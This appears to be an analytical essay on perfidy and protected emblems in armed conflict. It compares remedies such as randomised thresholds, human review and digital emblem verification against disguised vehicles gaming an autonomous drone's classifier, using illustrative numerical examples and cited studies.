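In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, Corn, a former US Army legal adviser, argues that the law should recognise attempted perfidy as a violation. The law mainly encourages soldiers to distinguish themselves from civilians by offering them immunity. An army that captures an enemy soldier can't prosecute him for fighting if he obeyed the laws of war. This gives no incentive to members of armed groups in civil wars, who have no such immunity to lose. Some lawyers also believe that a state's soldiers keep their immunity even if they fail to distinguish themselves. The ban on perfidy is supposed to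 supply the missing deterrent, but it doesn't apply if the deception fails to hurt anyone.

Suicide attacks show what this would add. Suppose ten bombers approach checkpoints disguised as civilians. Three kill soldiers and die in the blasts, and guards arrest the other seven. Only the three dead bombers committed perfidy, so no one can be tried for it. Prosecutors may be able to charge members of an armed group with attempted murder under ordinary criminal law, but a state's soldier might claim immunity.

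The change would matter less for false red crosses, because any improper use of that emblem is already a violation. It would also not cover a disguised convoy that aimed to destroy only unmanned launchers, since nobody in it was trying to kill, injure or capture anyone. Prosecutors would also find it harder to prove intent without a completed attack, since a man arrested in civilian clothes with a rifle in his car may have been fleeing an ambush rather than planning one.

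Digital emblems could make some cases easier to prove. If a military server displays a signed emblem, anyone who saved a copy can show whose key signed it, and the public logs make it hard to deny owning the key. The accused could still say that someone had stolen the key.

A hospital that wants to prosecute its attacker can prove that its emblem was available at the time, but not that the attacker read it, because covert inspection is designed to hide that. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between covert inspection and proof. As long as inspection stays covert, only the attacker's own records could show whether the attacker read the emblem.

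### Responses between attacking and leaving alone

An army can reduce the benefit of a disguise without attacking anyone who might be protected. In the earlier drone example, a published threshold of 0.6 led the drones to spare 40 medical vehicles and 20 disguised ones. If the army has enough drones to follow 30 of these 60 vehicles until they stop, and picks them at random, it will follow about ten of the disguised ones.

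Now suppose 35 of the medical vehicles have valid certificates and none of the impostors does. The drones can follow all 25 uncertified vehicles, so they will be watching when the impostors unload their rockets, and they won't attack the five ambulances that have no certificates. If the militia steals keys for five trucks, those five will escape notice, but the drones will still follow the other 15. Certificates are useful here because the army uses them to decide which vehicles to watch, not which ones to attack.

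Tracking takes drones away from other work, and following a real ambulance may reveal a field hospital that had reason to stay hidden. An impostor also remains dangerous while it is being tracked. The imaginary convoy on the highway released its armed drones within minutes, so the defenders would have had to keep their distance or take cover while they watched.

If an air force delays a strike on a depot with a suspicious red cross until someone has confirmed what is inside, the militia that painted the cross gains a day of safety instead of permanent protection. But a day is enough time to move a mobile rocket launcher.

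A robotaxi could back away slowly when somebody blocks it and the road behind is clear. Fulop's attacker blocked his car for about six minutes, and by backing away it might have escaped sooner without driving at anyone. But a reversing car might hit someone its sensors had missed, and a gang that knew the rule could force it into an alley. Backing away would also have been useless in Los Angeles, where five men surrounded the car.

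Software can pass an unfinished check to another tool, as ESET advises for files that a code scanner refuses to read. Linker gives similar advice for emblems signed with a key that the checker has no reason to trust. The checker shouldn't accept such an emblem yet, but should try to confirm the key another way, perhaps by calling the health ministry. The extra check takes time, and it adds little if the same trick works on both tools.

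### When the protected people are real

Verification helps against feigning but not against shielding, because a clinic with a militia's rocket launcher in its courtyard still has a genuine certificate and real patients. Linker and colleagues don't allow a digital emblem on anything that also serves a military purpose, so a hospital that stored an army's files on its server would have to remove the server's emblem, even though the server would still hold real patients' records.

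Graded responses can still reduce what the militia gains. The army can keep watching the courtyard and strike the launcher after it drives away, so the clinic protects the launcher only while it stays there. This works only if the launcher must leave the courtyard to fire.

The army can also use a smaller weapon. If its limit is ten expected civilian deaths and its usual bomb would kill everyone in the courtyard, the militia needs 11 people there to prevent a strike. If a smaller missile would kill only a quarter of them, the militia needs 41. This way, the army makes shielding harder without discounting the shields' lives.

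The smaller missile is more likely to miss the launcher or leave it working, and the aircraft may have to fly closer to use it. It can also lead to more civilian deaths. With 11 people in the courtyard, the army would have called off the bombing, but it may go ahead with the smaller missile, which would kill about three of them on average.

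## One case under each remedy, and the facts that decide

The drone example allows a comparison of the remedies on one scale. As before, 40 medical vehicles have scores from 0.6 to 1.0, which their crews can't raise. Another 80 hostile vehicles have scores from 0 to 0.6, which their crews will raise by up to 0.15, the point at which the effort equals the value of being spared. The results are averages that illustrate how the remedies work, not estimates of how any real weapon would perform.

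| Remedy | Wrongly spared | Wrongly denied | Beats a published 0.60 if one denial counts for fewer sparings than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold of 0.60 | 20 | 0 | – |
| Published threshold of 0.675 | 10 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Published threshold of 0.75 | 0 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Secret 0.60 that the enemy believes to be 0.75 | 0 | 0 | Always better |
| The same after a leak | 20 | 0 | No difference |
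| Coin toss between 0.60 and 0.75, with known odds | 5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| The same, if only hostile vehicles get a second toss | 11.25 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Threshold drawn evenly from the whole range 0.60 to 0.75 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Human review of scores from 0.60 to 0.75, catching 70% of disguises | 1.8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| The same, catching 10% | 16.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Verification that cuts the affordable increase to 0.03 | 4 | 0 | Always better |
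| The same, if a tenth of medical vehicles lack credentials and the drone treats them as hostile | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One formula covers the coin toss and the human review. If a disguise that just reaches 0.60 works with probability *P*, it is worth only *P* times as much, so crews will raise their scores by at most 0.15*P*. That means 20*P* vehicles use a disguise, and a share *P* of those get through:

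wrongly spared = 20*P*²

With the coin toss, *P* is one half, so ten crews use a disguise and five get through. With reviewers who catch 70 percent, *P* is 0.3, so six try and 1.8 get through. A check deters some impostors and catches others, so halving a disguise's chance of success cuts the number of successes by three quarters. But the deterrence depends on the militia knowing how good the check is. If the militia thought the reviewers never caught anyone, all 20 crews would try and six would get through.

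Drawing the threshold from the whole range is better than tossing a coin between its ends. Each increase of 0.01 above 0.60 adds one fifteenth to the chance of being spared, but takes resources worth one fifteenth of the value of being spared. A hostile crew must also use resources to reach 0.60, which gains it nothing, so it loses overall by using a disguise. This lottery meets the condition that Braverman and Garg set for making honesty everyone's best response. Under both lotteries, an average of 7.5 medical vehicles are still denied protection, and an army could lawfully use either lottery only if the drone inspected those vehicles instead of attacking them.

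Verification works here by making each increase in score cost five times as much. Cutting the benefit of being spared to a fifth would have the same effect, because only the ratio of benefit to cost matters.

A commander who thinks one lost ambulance is as bad as ten spared trucks would reject the two lotteries and the two stricter thresholds. He would accept reviewers who catch 70 percent of disguises, but not reviewers who catch 10 percent. He would also accept verification if every medical vehicle had credentials.

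### Real civilians on the trucks

Now suppose the militia puts 11 civilians on each of its 80 trucks, in plain view, and the drone may not attack if it expects more than ten civilian deaths. The drone holds its fire against all 80. The trucks no longer need a medical disguise, so it doesn't matter whether the threshold for recognising ambulances is secret or random. A perfect reviewer would only confirm that the civilians are real. Verification would show that the trucks are not ambulances, but the drone still could not attack, because civilians are protected without a certificate.

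The army could hide or randomize its limit on civilian deaths instead, but this would help only when the militia guessed too low and civilians died. If the militia put six people on each truck, for example, strikes on 20 trucks could kill 120.

Following the trucks until the passengers get off would still work if the army had enough drones and the militia could not fire with the passengers on board. A smaller missile that killed a quarter of those on board would lower the expected deaths per truck to 2.75, well within the limit, but using it against all 80 trucks would kill about 220 civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*, the American military's manual requires feasible precautions to reduce the risk to human shields, and this requirement also applies when judging whether an attack would be excessive. Staying under the limit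 of ten deaths therefore does not by itself justify killing two or three people on every truck.

### How long a secret lasts

If the threshold stays secret for a share *q* of the time it is in use, the drone wrongly spares 20(1 − *q*) vehicles on average. If both kinds of error count equally, secrecy does better than the draw from the whole range when it lasts more than 62.5 percent of that time, and better than full verification when it lasts more than 80 percent. If an army can replace its threshold every week, each one needs to stay secret for only a few days.

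Tax offices and card companies act on the belief that secrets last long enough to be useful. Swire (2015) argues in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that secrets that once would have lasted 25 or 50 years now come out much sooner. In a preview of the paper for Just Security, he cites the 2015 breach that exposed the personnel records of 22 million American government employees and family members. That evidence concerns large archives, whereas a threshold is a single number that an enemy can also work out by testing the drone.

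Geary and Gouk's hidden classifier lost its advantage within about 100 shared reports. They also tested a designer who announces several candidate classifiers but hides which one is in use. When gaming the classifier was easy, simulated applicants could not identify it by watching other people's results and had to probe it deliberately. This approach may protect a bank better than an army, because most bank applicants want a loan, while an enemy can send out test vehicles.

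Leaking a decision rule can be expensive. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites research on a welfare programme in Colombia. After local officials learned the eligibility formula, manipulation amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

An army could use the drone's records to measure how long its threshold stays secret. While the militia believes the threshold is 0.75, no vehicles cluster at the real value of 0.60. After a leak, 20 hostile vehicles appear at almost exactly that score. The army would count the days between deployment and the first such cluster, over several changes of threshold. The cluster would be harder to see if the militia aimed for scores slightly above the threshold to be safe.

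### Whether an impostor can try again

In the row with a second toss, a hostile crew that the drone rejects can return the next day with the same paint, while an ambulance with a dying patient can't wait. The chance of getting through rises from 50 to 75 percent, so 15 crews use a disguise and 11.25 get through. If crews could return without limit, nearly all of the 20 that would use a disguise if it were certain to work would eventually get through. The draw from the whole range lets only 3.75 hostile vehicles through on two attempts, but unlimited attempts defeat it too.

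Human review has the same weakness if a different reviewer sees the vehicle each time and nobody keeps a record. Reviewers who catch 70 percent of disguises would let 5.2 hostile vehicles through instead of 1.8.

Several drones on one road have the opposite effect if each tosses its own coin and a vehicle must satisfy all of them. With two drones, 1.25 hostile vehicles get through, but 11.25 medical vehicles lose protection. Braverman and Garg warn that when several institutions each use a lottery, the final odds depend on how many institutions there are, so they would have to coordinate. The drones could coordinate by sharing one toss for each vehicle.

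*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) found that a designer who is still learning which classifier to use can benefit from making the random choice before people respond and letting them see it. In the drone example, doing so would help the enemy, who would use 20 disguises whenever the toss gave 0.60 and none when it gave 0.75. On average ten hostile vehicles would get through, twice as many as when the toss comes after the disguise.

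The lottery must also be believable. If the militia thought the coin toss was a bluff and the threshold was always 0.60, 20 crews would use a disguise and ten would get through. Geary and Gouk suggest that outsiders may have to audit the draws or be able to verify them.

Chakrabarti and Strauss disagreed with Martonosi and Barnett about whether probing helps the attacker because they considered different attackers. The first pair considered a terrorist group that could replace members whom the airport flagged, and the second considered a lone attacker, who had no replacement. For an army, the answer depends on what the other side loses when an attempt fails. The army could have some of its own soldiers play the impostors in an exercise, with a fixed number of trucks, and count how often they can reuse a disguise after the drone rejects it. In real operations, it could record how often a rejected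 vehicle comes back, though this requires recognising the vehicle under new paint.

### How well reviewers detect fakes

Advocates of human judgment expect people to notice what a rule misses, while critics point out that people often misjudge strangers or defer to software. Some measurements support each side, because results vary greatly with the task.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, had 30 Australian passport officers compare a person standing in front of them with a photograph. The officers accepted 14 percent of the false photographs and rejected 6 percent of the valid ones. The test was easier than detecting real fraud because the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers chose each false one from a small, varied group of students. Length of experience made no difference to accuracy, but some officers made no mistakes,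 so the researchers recommended selecting staff for face-matching ability.

The quality of a disguise can matter more than who checks it. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, members of the public checked the passport of a man wearing a realistic mask. They accepted him 82 percent of the time when the photo showed him in the mask, and 8 percent when it showed someone else.

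American airport screeners did even worse against people who were trying to beat them. Fortune (2015) reported that undercover testers got weapons and explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, but officers still missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Two years later, a source told ABC News that a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*).

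| Measured performance | Fakes accepted | Genuine cases rejected | Wrongly spared in the example | Wrongly denied in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport officers | 14% | 6% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| People judging whether a speaker is lying (Bond and DePaulo) | 53% | 39% | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Public, with a photo that matches the mask | 82% | Not measured | 13.4 | – |
| Airport screeners, 2015 | 96% | Not reported | 18.3 | – |

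Reviewing a drone's output may not resemble any of these tasks. The closest task is probably the one in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, where people checked lists of possible matches that software had produced. They made mistakes on about half the lists, and passport officers who checked about 60 a day did no better than students.

Detection also depends on how common fakes are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, although their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. In some of the experiments the paper cites, rarity alone raised miss rates from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices. Small studies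 tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller.

A successful review can therefore become less effective, because the reviewers see few fakes. If they missed only 10 percent of disguises, only two crews would try. If their miss rate then rose to 35 percent and the militia noticed, more crews would try, and about 2.5 hostile vehicles would get through instead of 0.2. The reviewers would probably also reject fewer real ambulances, since they would want more evidence before calling anything a fake.

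Planting known fakes among the real cases may counteract this and also measure performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and they found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added trials that contained one. Many countries already require airports to insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Planting only trucks with painted crosses might therefore do little to help an army's reviewers notice copied transponder codes.

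A test of reviewers would need to record both the fakes they accept and the genuine cases they reject, because reviewers can catch every fake by rejecting everything. The published airport results give only one of these errors. Outsiders may not see even that. In *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), an inspector general's office told Congress that it had run four covert tests since 2014 and that the results were classified. The tests can also be poor. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that in 2015 the screening agency found deficiencies in its own covert testing.

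### What imitation costs

Designers of digital emblems expect forging a signature to be far harder than painting a cross. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* points out that designers often choose indicators as if people could never alter the chosen ones and could freely alter the rest. Most indicators fall in between, so the paper measured directly how hard they are to alter.

Researchers gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, and paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to change than the variation in their length. The researchers then offered people money if the app guessed, for example, that they earned a high income. Revealing the formula behind the guesses reduced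 the accuracy of standard methods by 23 percent on average, but reduced the accuracy of a method that used the measurements of how hard each habit was to change by only about 8 percent.

An army could give a team a budget and a few trucks, and measure how much the team can raise the trucks' scores by faking each signal. The result matters for both randomization and verification. Drawing the threshold at random from between 0.60 and 0.75 keeps out every impostor only if hostile crews will raise their scores by no more than 0.15. If they would raise them by 0.30, 20 crews would aim for 0.75 and pass every time, while the drone would still deny protection to 7.5 medical vehicles. If stolen keys let crews raise their scores by 0.09 instead of 0.03, verification would let through 12 hostile vehicles instead of four.

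*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* argues that today's rule changes how hard the system will be to game later. If so, the army would have to repeat the exercise after each change to the rule, preferably with people who had seen the previous disguises. It would also have to test how far a suicide attacker could go if he ignored the money and effort involved.

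### How the two errors are weighed

The first four questions are factual, but this one is partly about values. Reviewers who catch only 10 percent of disguises make more total errors than the coin toss, 17.7 to 12.5. But they reject so few real ambulances that they are still the better choice for anyone who thinks one denial is worse than about 1.9 sparings.

The law limits the choice of threshold but doesn't set a number, and even specialists disagree about how to apply it. *Unreliable protection* (2020) surveyed experts on when civilian deaths are excessive compared with the military advantage. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries and 234 military officers. The paper found too little agreement within either group to consider the protection of civilians reliable, even where armies try to obey the rule. Two commanders with the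 same drone and the same facts might therefore choose different thresholds in good faith.

According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the 2016 edition of the American manual denied that customary law requires soldiers to presume civilian status when in doubt, but the 2023 edition adopted such a presumption. The older manual had objected that this would require more certainty than is realistic in war, according to another Lieber Institute article. The U.S. Department of Defense said of the new edition that commanders may still act quickly on a good-faith assessment of the information they have. In the drone example, the presumption makes a threshold of 0.60 easier to defend than one of 0.75, but it doesn't determine how many spared trucks are too many.

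Researchers could measure part of what the weight depends on by estimating how many people die when a drone attacks an ambulance or a crew stops using the roads, and how many die in attacks by vehicles that a drone has spared. If the first number were 3 and the second were 1.5, someone who counted all deaths equally would set the weight at 2 and be indifferent between the coin toss and a published threshold of 0.60. Someone else could accept both numbers and still choose a higher weight, because the army kills the people in the ambulance, while the militia kills the victims of the spared truck.
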